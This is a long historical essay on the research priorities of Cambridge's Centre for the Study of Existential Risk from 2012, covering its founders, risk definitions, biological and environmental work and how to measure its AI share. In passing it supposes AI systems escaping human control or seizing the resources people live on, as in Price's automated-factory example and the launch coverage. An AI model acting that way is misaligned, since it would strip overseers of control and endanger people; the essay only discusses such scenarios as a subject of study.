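# The research priorities of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2012

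## The centre, the risks it studies and how to measure its priorities

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a small research centre within Cambridge University. Its staff study risks that could wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation, and look for ways to reduce them. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012. Its work on particular dangers falls mostly into four areas: artificial intelligence (AI), biology, the environment and nuclear weapons. CSER's *About us* page lists a full-time team of fourteen, though that figure is some years old. In a team of that size, one or two appointments can shift what the whole centre works on.

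CSER has been part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), in Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities, since November 2023 (University of Cambridge, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, 2023). The institute's other two centres work on AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which CSER launched in 2016, studies the nature, ethics and effects of the technology, and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI develops it. CSER's remit is the only one of the three in ITH's *Our Research* that does not mention AI by name. It refers more broadly to extreme risks from "emerging technologies and human activity".

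In a progress report written after September 2019, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) set itself three goals: understanding, impact and field-building. Understanding means research, much of which draws on ethics, political philosophy and the philosophy of science. When there is too little data for a forecast, CSER often uses structured expert elicitation, which questions experts in a way that tries to control for their biases. In one version, participants investigate a question, discuss it and give estimates, which the organisers then aggregate.

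Impact mostly means advising governments and companies. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* credits CSER with creating a parliamentary group on future generations and changing international norms on publishing AI research, though the university is describing its own centre. Field-building is the least familiar of the goals. Few academics considered themselves specialists in existential risk when CSER began, and the centre has tried to increase their number through workshops, a regular conference and advice to new research centres and philanthropists.

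### What counts as an existential risk

*Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues submitted to a UK parliamentary committee, gives the fullest statement of CSER's definitions. It defines a global catastrophic risk as a risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity would recover. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold. Some put it at the death of 10% of the human population, which today would be about 800 million people, and others at ten million deaths. The Black Death exceeded both. Avin and colleagues add that no such catastrophe has occurred in living memory. This is true under the 10% threshold but not the lower one, since the Second World War killed several times ten million people.

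Existential risk is narrower than global catastrophic risk. Avin and colleagues follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining it as a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential. A plague that killed half of all people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors and their descendants could never rebuild. By this definition, no existential catastrophe has yet happened to humans, so nobody can estimate its frequency from past cases, the way insurers do for floods. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the extinction of other species.

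The remit of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is wider than Bostrom's definition of existential risk. It includes the collapse of civilisation, from which people might recover, and by December 2026 the Centre was describing its subject as "existential and global catastrophic risks". To justify studying famine or six degrees of warming, a researcher there needs to show only that it could cause enormous harm, whereas under Bostrom's definition they would have to argue that humanity might never recover. The wider remit probably leaves more room for work on climate, volcanoes and regional wars alongside AI.

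### Four risk areas, and work that crosses them

CSER's *Risks from Artificial Intelligence* separates accidents from misuse. Accidents happen because AI systems often go wrong in ways their designers did not predict, and more powerful systems could do more damage. Misuse covers people who use such systems to cause harm. The example closest to CSER's interest in governance is a race in which several groups compete to be first with an advanced system, because of its economic and military value, and destabilise relations between them much as an arms race would. CSER drafted this account when most AI systems did one narrow job and the striking example of progress was a program that had taught itself the board game Go. General-purpose models have since made that description out of date, but the distinction between accidents and misuse does not depend on it.

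The biological area covers natural pandemics, laboratory research and military biotechnology. One concern in CSER's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* is an outbreak of unknown origin in a place with few medical resources. Avin and colleagues use disease to show how they think any extreme risk works. A global catastrophe requires a critical system that the threat pushes past its safe limits (here the human body), a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world (travel and contact between people), and a failure to prevent or contain it (nobody identifies the pathogen in time). Without any one of these, the outbreak may still be terrible, but it does not become a global catastrophe.

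In its environmental research, CSER worries less about the expected amount of warming than about the small chance of far more. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the Global Environment* cites estimates by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman for a medium-high path of emissions. They put the chance that the planet eventually warms by 6°C at about one in ten, and the chance of 10°C at about 3%. CSER calls these figures highly uncertain. Thawing permafrost could lead to such extreme warming because it releases greenhouse gases that warm the planet further. CSER's environmental research also covers the collapse of ecosystems that supply food and water, and the dangers of trying to cool the planet artificially.

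Nuclear weapons are the oldest of these subjects and have the least secure place at CSER. On becoming its director in 2023, the historian Matthew Connelly told the University of Cambridge that even a fairly small nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could send up clouds of soot that would cool the Earth and cause famine worldwide. Most of the deaths would be in countries that had no part in the war. Yet in a commentary on cyberattacks against nuclear systems, written in or after 2018, CSER conceded that it and similar centres did not often examine nuclear risk. It explained that the risk had been fairly steady for decades, with national and international institutions already in charge of it, and that official secrecy made it hard to study.

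Much of CSER's output falls outside the four categories because it is cross-cutting, meaning research on methods, governance or systems that applies to several risks at once. In its research on global justice, for example, CSER argues that inequality makes many different disasters worse by leaving poor communities exposed to climate change and disease, keeping the people most at risk out of decisions, and slowing recovery afterwards. Another example is its research on "epistemic security", a society's capacity to agree on the facts and act together in a crisis. A country that has lost this capacity will handle both pandemics and food shortages badly.

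Some at CSER would go further and object to the four-way division itself. Avin and colleagues call it "dangerously simplistic" to look at hazards one at a time, since a hazard becomes a catastrophe only through the society it strikes. They have a point, and it makes it harder to measure how much of the centre's effort goes to AI. For example, a chapter on machine learning in nuclear command systems concerns AI and nuclear weapons equally, so any count has to assign it to one category or split it between them.

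### Five ways to measure a portfolio

A centre's research portfolio is how it divides its publications, staff, events and money among subjects. The AI share is the part of that portfolio concerned with risks from AI, and the term means little unless one specifies which of these four is being measured.

The quickest way to measure a centre's priorities is to look at the research themes it advertises. In February 2025 the website menu of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had seven research headings. AI, biology and the environment had one each, and the other four were cross-cutting: global systemic risk, global justice, "A Science of Global Risk" and "Managing Extreme Technological Risks". Nuclear weapons had no heading, even though in 2023 the University of Cambridge had published a CSER poll on how much the British and American public knew about nuclear winter. The list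 can also be out of date, because a heading may stay up for years after the people who worked under it have left.

The centre's priorities look different when measured by its events. The call for posters in C2D3's *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2026) listed one session each on climate, AI and emerging technologies, nuclear weapons and geopolitics, and pandemics, plus an open session. By this measure, nuclear weapons and AI ranked equally. But a conference programme reflects what the organisers want a wider community to discuss, and they may well give equal space to subjects on which their own staff spend very unequal amounts of time.

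Publications can be counted, but it is hard to decide what each is about and how much of it to credit to CSER. CSER's own web page on AI risk lists papers on the evolution of animal brains and on the history and philosophy of the Event Horizon Telescope, an astronomy project, probably because each has an author who also publishes on AI. *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, appears under both AI and biology, so adding up the two lists would count it twice. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), one of the best-known reports with CSER's name on it, has 26 authors, most of them from elsewhere. Counting it as one CSER publication gives it the same weight as a paper that one CSER researcher worked on alone for a year.

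Counting staff avoids some of this, but people work on more than one subject. The staff list in the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* has 53 entries across the three centres and gives job titles and centres, but not research topics. It lists Shahar Avin as an assistant research professor at CSER. Avin has written on the misuse of AI, on how to classify global catastrophic risks of every kind and, with CSER's present director Sonja Amadae, on machine learning and nuclear weapons. One could count Avin under AI, cross-cutting work or both, and in a team this small the choice would visibly change the total.

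Money is the hardest measure to follow. An earmarked grant can be spent only on a stated subject or post, while the centre decides how to spend general support, and many grants fall somewhere between. Suppose a foundation gives £2 million for research on "extreme technological risk", and the centre uses it to hire four people, three of whom turn out to write mainly about AI. None of the money is earmarked for AI, but three quarters of the staff it pays for work mainly on that subject. The AI share of their publications could be higher still if those three publish short conference papers while the fourth writes a book.

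The sums in this example are invented, but grants of this type exist. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* concerns a CSER project that covered biology, the environment and AI, though its title names none of them. Even so, the foundation's summary does not treat the three subjects quite equally. It contrasts biology and the environment, which already have regulations, with AI, which is advancing fast and "has yet to be checked".

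All of these measures also depend on whether work by CFI counts as CSER's. CFI, which is devoted to AI, grew out of CSER, and the two have shared researchers, papers and a joint programme. Including CFI's work raises the AI share, while excluding it can make CSER appear to be doing less on AI when its people have only moved that work to CFI.

### Three explanations for the work on AI

Measuring how much priority CSER gives AI would not explain why it does so. AI was a speculative concern in 2012, and the centre could have treated it as a minor one, given Cambridge's strengths in biology, climate science and the history of the nuclear age.

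The first candidate is founder influence, meaning the effect of the founders' prior interests on what the centre studies. The founders could exert it directly, by setting the agenda, or long afterwards, through the people they hired and the donors they knew.

Funder influence is an effect of donors' preferences. It can work through earmarked money or, less visibly, when applicants propose what they expect donors to support and don't submit their other ideas.

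Independent judgement means that researchers set the priorities based on their own assessment of the risks and of what they can contribute. For example, a researcher who thinks nuclear war is the more likely disaster may still choose to study AI because fewer people are working on it.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, even of a single paper. For example, a founder might introduce a donor who already cares about AI, the donor might pay for a post, and the person who takes it might have studied AI anyway. A record of the grant would show only the donor's role.

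Effective altruism makes it harder to separate donors' influence from researchers' own judgement. Members of this movement try to work out, by evidence and argument, where their money or careers will do the most good, and many have concluded that risks from AI deserve a high priority. Some of CSER's donors and staff came from the movement. When a donor and a researcher from it both favour research on AI risk, the money may have steered the research, or both people may have found the same arguments convincing.

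Researchers can also influence donors. According to the University of Cambridge, CSER's staff have advised philanthropic funders on emerging areas of risk research they could support. An AI grant made on that advice would look the same in the accounts as one from a funder who had wanted AI research from the start.

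## 2011 to 2014: three founders and a centre without researchers

CSER began with a chance conversation. In late August 2011, the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports research on basic questions in physics, held a conference in Copenhagen where Jaan Tallinn spoke about AI. He warned that machines more intelligent than humans might wipe humanity out. He had no doubt that people would build such machines in the near future, and he wanted more people to think about the danger. A blogger at Backreaction described the talk in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), but expected AI to take much longer than Tallinn did and admitted to not taking the subject very seriously.

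Huw Price was at the same conference and happened to share a taxi to dinner with Tallinn. According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), Price thought he had better talk to a founder of Skype, and asked what he did these days. Tallinn answered that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the risk from AI more seriously. In his *New York Times* essay *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalled that Tallinn put his chance of dying in an AI-related accident as high as his chance of dying from heart disease or cancer. Two months earlier, Price had given the University of Cambridge a slightly stronger version, in which Tallinn thought the AI accident more likely, though only in his pessimistic moments. Price gave both accounts more than a year after the ride, and in both he was impressed that the worry came from someone who had spent his career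 in software.

Price was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. He already knew Martin Rees, then Master of Trinity College, who had been writing about man-made catastrophes for years. Price thought he could be "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles. He and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge so that the three could meet. Hebden writes that they agreed at that meeting to set up the centre.

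The lecture was probably the one that Tallinn gave on 1 February 2012 for Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012) summarises that lecture, which was entirely about AI. Tallinn described a staircase on which each force that controls the Earth's future creates the one that replaces it: evolution produced humans, human technology was now taking over from evolution, and machines with general intelligence would come next. He thought such a machine would most likely emerge by accident, from a bug in a program, and he wanted regulation to prevent it. If this was the right lecture, the founders agreed on a centre for all existential risks during a visit devoted to AI.

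News of the plan had reached LessWrong, an online forum whose members often discussed AI risk, by April 2012. Price dates the centre's existence, "at least online", to June, when its website opened. CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012), one of the site's earliest articles, is dated August and discusses whether people should treat AI like a suspicious package.

### What the founders already thought

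Rees came to the subject through nuclear weapons. He was involved with the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as a student and, in the 1980s, with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control. His book *Our Final Century*, titled *Our Final Hour* in America, came out in 2003. Whitehead reports in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* that Rees put the chance that civilisation would end this century as high as 50:50.

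By 2012 his greatest worry was biology. He had publicly offered bets on a biological disaster that would kill about a million people. Soon after the launch he told WNYC Studios, an American radio producer, that the risks he had in mind were nuclear war, bioterrorism, pandemics, cyberterrorism, climate change and "perhaps" computer networks that develop a mind of their own. When the interviewer asked which was the least probable, he named the computer networks and said he hoped the probability was zero but didn't know.

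Tallinn's interest was much narrower. In 2007 he came across an online essay on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he then wrote a program to collect the rest of Yudkowsky's writings, more than a thousand pieces, and spent most of a year reading them. The two met in California, and Tallinn gave $5,000 to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked. When he got into the taxi in Copenhagen, he had been giving talks and funding research on the danger for some time.

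Price, the newcomer, had heard of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves until they leave humans far behind, but had never met anyone who thought it urgent. In his 2013 essay he disclaimed any great expertise and made a philosophical case for concern. He argued that human intelligence is the product of tight biological constraints. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on very little energy, and evolution had to build it from whatever existed before. Yet that intelligence is the reason humans control their environment, and it has hardly changed in thousands of years. Machines work under different constraints, so he thought technology might soon do what brains do, faster and better.

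Price answered doubts that a machine could ever really think by arguing that what matters is what it can control. An automated furniture factory that seized the resources people live on would be dangerous even if it could not do philosophy. He had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. But he saw no compelling reason to be confident that humans would come through such a change in good shape, which he thought was enough to justify concern.

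This argument supports studying AI, but not ahead of anything else. Price gave no probability and no way to compare AI with other dangers. He seems to have been aware of the difficulty, because in the same essay he described a Cambridge zoologist who worried most about designer bacteria and found AI risk comparatively far-fetched.

Two of the founders came to the centre through AI and the third, Rees, through weapons and disease. Hebden writes that "under Rees' influence" CSER quickly took on a broad range of topics, including synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering. She cites no document for this, but she had interviewed Price and probably heard it from him. Her claim also fits earlier accounts. Price noted in 2013 that biotechnology got most of the attention in Rees's work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later ran the centre, wrote around the time of the launch that Tallinn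 and Price were very concerned about AI, while Rees put biological risks first. The evidence on climate and geoengineering is weaker. Rees included climate change in his list for the radio, but no account from those years shows him urging the centre to work on it. If Hebden is right, the earliest known case of founder influence at CSER moved it away from AI.

The founders also disagreed about what kind of centre they wanted. At an anniversary panel reported by CSER (2021), Tallinn recalled three different visions: a centre with strong links to the British government, one that would increase the subject's impact in the world, and one for deep academic research. CSER's account does not match visions to founders, but the first was presumably Rees's, since he had long pressed Cambridge to engage more with policy. None of the three implies a preference for AI over biology or climate, so they do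 little to explain the centre's choice of research topics.

All three founders did agree on one limit, which Price expressed by defining existential risks, roughly, as catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault" because they arise from human technology. He set aside asteroids and volcanoes as better studied and arguably less serious. This definition was narrower than the remit CSER later adopted, and it favoured new technologies, including AI, over natural hazards.

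### The launch and the robots

The University of Cambridge announced the proposed centre on 25 November 2012 in an article titled *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*. The article listed the risks as developments in "bio and nanotechnology", extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence", but did not include nuclear war. The word "even" suggests that AI was the risk whose inclusion most needed justifying.

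The rest of the article had different proportions. About half of its twenty paragraphs are on machine intelligence, while biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change get no paragraph of their own. The article begins with the mathematician Jack Good and takes the "last invention" of its title from his 1965 paper, where the phrase refers to an ultra-intelligent machine. The emphasis on AI may reflect who spoke to the press office more than any research plan. Every direct quotation is from Price, who talked about AI and the taxi, and none is from Rees.

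Newspapers and websites emphasised robots and AI in their coverage of the launch. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* had a picture of the Terminator above a story that listed the centre's subjects as biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change. Legge (2012), *Will machines kill mankind?*, in the *Independent*, and The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots taking* (2012) also left the other risks out of their headlines. The Inquirer's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) had a more general headline, but AI was the only technology it named as a threat.

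The best measure of the coverage is an amateur count on LessWrong. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (betterthanwell, 2012) linked to sixteen news stories, and a reader went through them. Eight had a picture from the Terminator films and eleven mentioned the films in the text. Only one, from *New Scientist*, had neither a Terminator picture nor a reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger or to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The sixteen were hand-picked from the 119 sources that Google News listed, so the proportions are rough, but the tendency to refer to science fiction films is clear.

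The *New Scientist* report, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan 2012), gave equal prominence to four dangers: robots that escape human control, nuclear war, plagues designed in laboratories, and climate change. Newshub's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* listed much the same four as the "four greatest threats", which it took from the *Huffington Post*. They correspond closely to the areas CSER later worked on. It is unclear whether the founders or journalists put nuclear war on these lists.

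In a comment on betterthanwell's post, Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the publicity as a deliberate and well-orchestrated campaign. Price told reporters that people tended to regard AI risk as "flakey" and that he wanted to push it forward in the respectable scientific community. Rees drew almost the opposite lesson from the coverage, saying in his radio interview that the risks journalists liked best might be the least probable ones and that academics were needed to redress the balance. A centre could serve both purposes, although Rees wanted one partly to keep robots from crowding out other risks.

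### Seed money and a lost bid

Despite the headlines, CSER had no employees in November 2012 and had published no research. The founders had other jobs. Tallinn paid the first bills, and *Popular Science* puts his initial outlay in 2012 at close to $200,000. The money went mainly on fundraising, but also on lectures, workshops and publicity. It also paid the Future of Humanity Institute, directed by Nick Bostrom, for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, hosted CSER.

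Price had approached the Oxford institute after the launch to propose joint funding applications. Its staff had an interest in helping because they expected a second centre, bearing Cambridge's name, to improve the standing of the whole field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the renamed organisation to which Tallinn had given his $5,000, also helped. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, offered advice and some of its volunteers. These early helpers came largely from the small community already worried about AI.

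In January 2013 researchers from the two universities applied to the European Research Council for a grant to create "A New Science of Existential Risk". The investigators were Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, an expert on sustainability and on obligations between generations. The grant would have paid for a five-year research programme, and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to begin hiring a full team in spring 2014 if the bid succeeded. The bid passed the first two rounds but failed in the last. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council also failed, despite doing well with reviewers.

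In the discussion under *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the European bid a long shot because it asked for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline. In August 2015 the same council gave Bostrom €2 million to study how to make decisions about speculative but potentially catastrophic threats (Oxford Martin School, *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats*, 2015), so the subject itself was evidently not the obstacle.

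The lost bid was for cross-cutting work, judging by its title and investigators. If it had won, CSER's first researchers would probably have spent five years on that work, with AI as one case. Even though it failed, the application brought in Dasgupta, who later chaired the centre's management committee and whose concerns were environmental.

Two new donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, then added to Tallinn's money. CSER described Wage as working in finance and giving to the causes that his research suggested were most important. He belonged to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers advice organisation. Elenowitz ran Golden Seeds, a New York investment fund, and had previously worked with Cambridge's fundraising office. Their gifts paid for a year of workshops, lectures, grant-writing, networking and publicity. CSER did not describe the money as earmarked for AI or any other risk.

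One reader of Ó hÉigeartaigh's update found it strange that the founders did not pay for the centre or run it themselves. He replied that Price and Rees did not have that kind of wealth and that Tallinn was also supporting other organisations. He added that a centre that raised money from respected academic funders would probably look more reputable than one funded by its own organisers. Price told Hebden that the founders had filled the advisory board with extremely well-respected people to counter any impression of flakiness. By 2014 the board had 26 scientists, including Stephen Hawking and the geneticist George Church.

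It is uncertain when Ó hÉigeartaigh began. Hebden writes that CSER brought him on board in November 2012, but in his comment around the launch that month, Ó hÉigeartaigh said he was not officially involved. In August 2013 he signed the update as acting academic manager, while still working for the Oxford institute. The University of Cambridge dates his employment there from April 2015. Most likely he helped informally at first, worked part-time from the summer of 2013 and became a Cambridge employee in 2015, but Hebden's date remains hard to reconcile with Ó hÉigeartaigh's own comment.

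### The first events, by subject

Because CSER had no researchers, its early priorities show mainly in its events. Several dealt with technological risk in general. In February 2014 Price led a workshop at Arizona State University with the same title as the failed European bid (Baum 2014, *January-February 2014 Newsletter*). Later that month the three founders gave CSER's first public lecture, "Existential Risk: Surviving the 21st Century", to more than 300 people. The lecture's abstract mentions no particular technology. The Cambridge branches of 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, both effective altruist groups, co-hosted the event (CSER 2014).

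The most ambitious event was a workshop in Berlin on 19 September 2014. The German government's scientific attaché had approached CSER in October 2013, and the foreign, research and defence ministries hosted the meeting. The technologies on the agenda were AI, biotechnology and research on pathogens (CSER 2014). Ten people attended for CSER, including its three founders as well as Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. CSER was still short of money, so a software engineer, Paul Crowley, paid for their flights and hotels. CSER said the workshop could not have happened without him.

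More events dealt solely with biology than with any other single subject. The Berlin contacts led to a workshop on managing risk in biotechnology, which CSaP describes as a British Foreign Office event, and to another on flu transmission research in December 2014. Early in 2015 CSER opened a monthly seminar series with a debate on experiments that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, had multiplied the small chance of an accidental release by the number of people a pandemic could kill, and calculated an expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths for each year that one laboratory did such work. He told Hebden that the research would be too dangerous even if his figure were a thousand times too high, which would still mean two deaths a year per laboratory. Derek Smith of Cambridge, a co-author of the original study,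 answered that the experiments showed which mutations mattered and how well vaccines worked. He said governments needed that knowledge to decide whether to spend millions preparing for a pandemic that might arise naturally.

CSER's one climate change event in these years was only loosely connected to the centre. In May 2014 Dasgupta co-organised a workshop at the Vatican with the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, and afterwards he urged the Pope to speak about the climate. The university later counted this among CSER's achievements, though Dasgupta was then an adviser to the centre, which had no research staff. There was no event specifically on nuclear weapons in these years. The surviving announcements also show none specifically on AI after Tallinn's lecture of February 2012, which took place before the centre existed.

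CSER emphasised biology partly because of the people it was dealing with. Price told Hebden that its European contacts, who were providing rooms and paying travel costs, seemed particularly interested in that side of the work. Flu research was also an easy subject for a debate because a Cambridge scientist was at the centre of a current dispute about it.

When Hebden wrote in April 2015, CSER was still a network of people with no physical home. But Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised enough money to hire three postdoctoral researchers, who were due to start by the summer.

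## 2015 to 2018: the first research programme

Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who had been working at Google, joined CSER in September 2015 and was briefly its only postdoctoral researcher. Yang Liu, a logician and decision theorist, came from Columbia University in October. Bonnie Wintle followed in early 2016 from the Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis, where she had worked on forecasting methods.

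All three had responded to a March 2015 call in which CSER (2015) invited proposals on any aspect of "extreme technological risk". CSER also had three projects ready, each with a Cambridge adviser: Partha Dasgupta for ethics, the conservation scientist William Sutherland for spotting risks early, and Robert Doubleday of the Centre for Science and Policy for responsible innovation.

In a post publicising the jobs, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that some disciplines had had little exposure to existential risk "due to founder effect and other factors". In genetics, a founder effect occurs when a population descended from a few individuals inherits their peculiarities. He evidently thought that the founders of the whole field, not just of CSER, had left it too narrow, and he wanted the new posts to widen it. Of the three people CSER hired, only Liu came to work on AI.

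### Why the project covered a class of risks

CSER's next hiring round specified the work more closely. It was for "Managing Extreme Technological Risk", a project that Price directed from October 2015 to September 2018 with funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The foundation's summary describes extreme technological risks as catastrophic threats from new technologies such as AI and biotechnology, which might give very few people the power to do enormous harm or, in the case of AI, put that power beyond human control. It contrasts these risks with the older dangers of asteroids and nuclear war.

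CSER's *Managing extreme technological risks* describes the project more broadly than the foundation does. It covers "human technology and activity", and its examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, ecological collapse and advanced AI. A study of farming would seem odd under the foundation's description but fits fairly easily under CSER's, and CSER's researchers made full use of the broader scope.

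In the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk with the University of Cambridge* (2021), Ó hÉigeartaigh gave one reason for studying such different dangers together. People usually learn to manage a technology by making mistakes and not repeating them, but after some mistakes there might be no recovery. This is true of both engineered viruses and AI systems, so whoever is responsible for either has to act before the first accident. CSER presented the rest of its case as a hypothesis that researchers who studied these risks in one centre would have insights that separate specialists would miss. Studying the risks together probably also suited the three founders, who disagreed about which risk was the most serious and did not have to agree on one.

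CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) set out three sub-projects. The first, on evaluation, included the question of whether cost-benefit analysis works for small probabilities of vast losses. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected death toll as killing 8,000 people for certain, but it is far from obvious that the two are equally bad, particularly if extinction would also prevent future generations from existing.

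Another sub-project, on the culture of science, was based on the suspicion that scientists' ordinary habits are badly suited to managing extreme risks, and aimed to find ways to "tweak" them. The sub-project on responsible innovation was about how to make the developers of powerful technologies more aware of risk without discouraging them from innovating. Of the three sub-projects, only this one mentioned AI in its advertisement, alongside biotechnology and geoengineering. A fourth strand was horizon scanning, a systematic search for developments that few people have noticed yet.

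By August 2016 CSER had grown from one researcher to eight. The table lists the postdoctoral researchers named in CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), including Tatsuya Amano, who was about to start.

| Researcher | Arrived | Field | First subject at CSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | September 2015 | Philosophy of science | Classifying catastrophic risks |
| Yang Liu | October 2015 | Logic and decision theory | Decision theory for advanced AI |
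| Bonnie Wintle | February 2016 | Risk analysis | Horizon scanning |
| Catherine Rhodes | By August 2016 | Biotechnology governance | Biological risk; managing the project |
| Julius Weitzdörfer | By August 2016 | Law | Disaster law and risky technologies |
| Simon Beard | By August 2016 | Philosophy | Population ethics and future generations |
| Adrian Currie | By August 2016 | Philosophy of science | Extreme risk and the culture of science |
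| Tatsuya Amano | September 2016 | Conservation science | Catastrophic environmental risk |

Half of them were philosophers or logicians, and Liu was still the only one working mainly on AI, although CFI was about to open with its own AI posts. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained in the same update that CSER's first successful grants had been heavy on philosophy and social science, partly because of its leadership, reputation and opportunities. He expected to hire more scientists and technologists later. The portfolio was therefore shaped by which grants a new centre could win, as well as by the founders' interests, the donors' wishes and the researchers' own judgement. With a philosopher as its academic director, CSER was well placed to win grants for philosophy.

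### Twenty issues in biological engineering

The main biological study was a horizon scan of biological engineering, the application of engineering methods to living things. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) used a procedure that Sutherland had developed in conservation research. The 27 participants came from universities, industry, security and policy in Britain and the United States.

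Each participant submitted between two and five issues that might have a substantial effect on global society. The organisers wanted issues of roughly the same breadth, because people tend to score very broad topics highly even though these are already familiar and too vague to act on. They circulated an example at five levels of detail. The changing regulation of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous was about the right level, while "dual-use" research, which can serve both good and harmful ends, was too broad and a single symposium on a moratorium was too narrow.

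After merging duplicates, the organisers had 70 issues. Participants scored each one from 1 to 1,000 for a combination of plausibility, novelty and likely effect over about twenty years, without knowing who had proposed which issue. Since some people score more generously than others, the organisers converted every score *x* into a Z score, (*x* − *m*)/*s*. Here *m* is the average of that person's scores and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Suppose one participant averages 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and another averages 300 with a standard deviation of 50. A 700 from the first and a 400 from the second both become a Z score of 2.

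The organisers ranked the issues by average Z score and cut them to a short list of 34. Participants could rescue an issue that was about to be dropped, and they saved two. Two or three people then looked into the evidence on each remaining issue. Most of them were not experts on the issue and had not proposed it, so the discussion did not depend on an enthusiast. At a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, the group went through the issues one by one and scored them again in private. It merged two of the top 20, which made room for the issue ranked 21st, and voted to replace brain-machine interfaces because they were not really biological engineering.

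The scores of the final twenty issues were so close that Wintle and colleagues grouped them by how soon each might matter instead of publishing them in rank order. The five that might matter within five years were artificial photosynthesis for making fuel, better photosynthesis in crops, new kinds of gene drive, human genome editing and the growth of military research. Ten more might matter in five to ten years, and the last five after that. Medicine and health issues did unexpectedly well, given that more of the participants worked on food, farming and the environment.

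Most of the issues on the list have little to do with the end of civilisation. They include the theft of trade secrets from seed companies, the brewing of illegal drugs with engineered yeast, and an international agreement on sharing the benefits of genetic resources. The participants had scored issues for their effect on society, good or bad, and had not been asked to identify catastrophes.

A few of the issues are close to CSER's concerns. A gene drive makes a trait spread through a wild population much faster than normal inheritance would, possibly to a whole species, and could disrupt an ecosystem. America's defence research agency, DARPA, provided almost 60% of the country's funding for synthetic biology in 2014, and Wintle and colleagues worried that research meant to counter a rival's biological weapons could produce such weapons. They also pointed out that safety rules rely on lists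 of named pathogens, so the rules may not clearly cover a virus assembled from several strains, however dangerous it is.

That last problem matters for the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Its members had agreed on little at their 2016 review conference. Rhodes and Malcolm Dando of the Bradford Disarmament Research Centre then led a workshop on how campaigners and academics could support the treaty, according to CSER's *Eighth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention*. CSER presented the horizon scan at the treaty members' 2017 meeting, and in 2018 to the scientific advisers of the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, people at the 2017 meeting found such exercises very useful because the convention was short of funds and struggling to keep up with the science. A successor, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (2020),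 drew on 38 participants from 13 countries.

CSER held other meetings on biology, including one on gene drives in October 2016 and one on extreme biological risks in March 2017. Rhodes wrote about when security justifies limits on scientific freedom, using the bird flu experiments as her main example. In the summer of 2016 she was the only CSER researcher listed as working on biological risk, but the centre was about to recruit another. By late 2018 Lalitha Sundaram was working on a new project about extreme risks from chronic disease, and CSER had just hired the zoologist Lauren Holt to support her.

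### Birds, farms and the Vatican

The environmental work is harder to judge. Some of it continued work that senior Cambridge academics were already doing. Rees and Dasgupta organised a series of workshops with the Vatican, beginning in May 2014. Accounts of CSER's achievements credit these meetings with influencing the Pope's 2015 encyclical on the environment and, through it, the Paris Agreement on climate change. The influence on the encyclical is plausible, since the Pope's academy of sciences had co-organised the 2014 workshop. The claim about the Paris Agreement would need much more evidence, because governments had been negotiating the agreement for years.

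A further workshop, held with the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in 2017, covered species extinction, and Dasgupta edited a book based on it, *Biological Extinction*. The workshop would probably have taken place without CSER, because the series began before the centre had a research programme.

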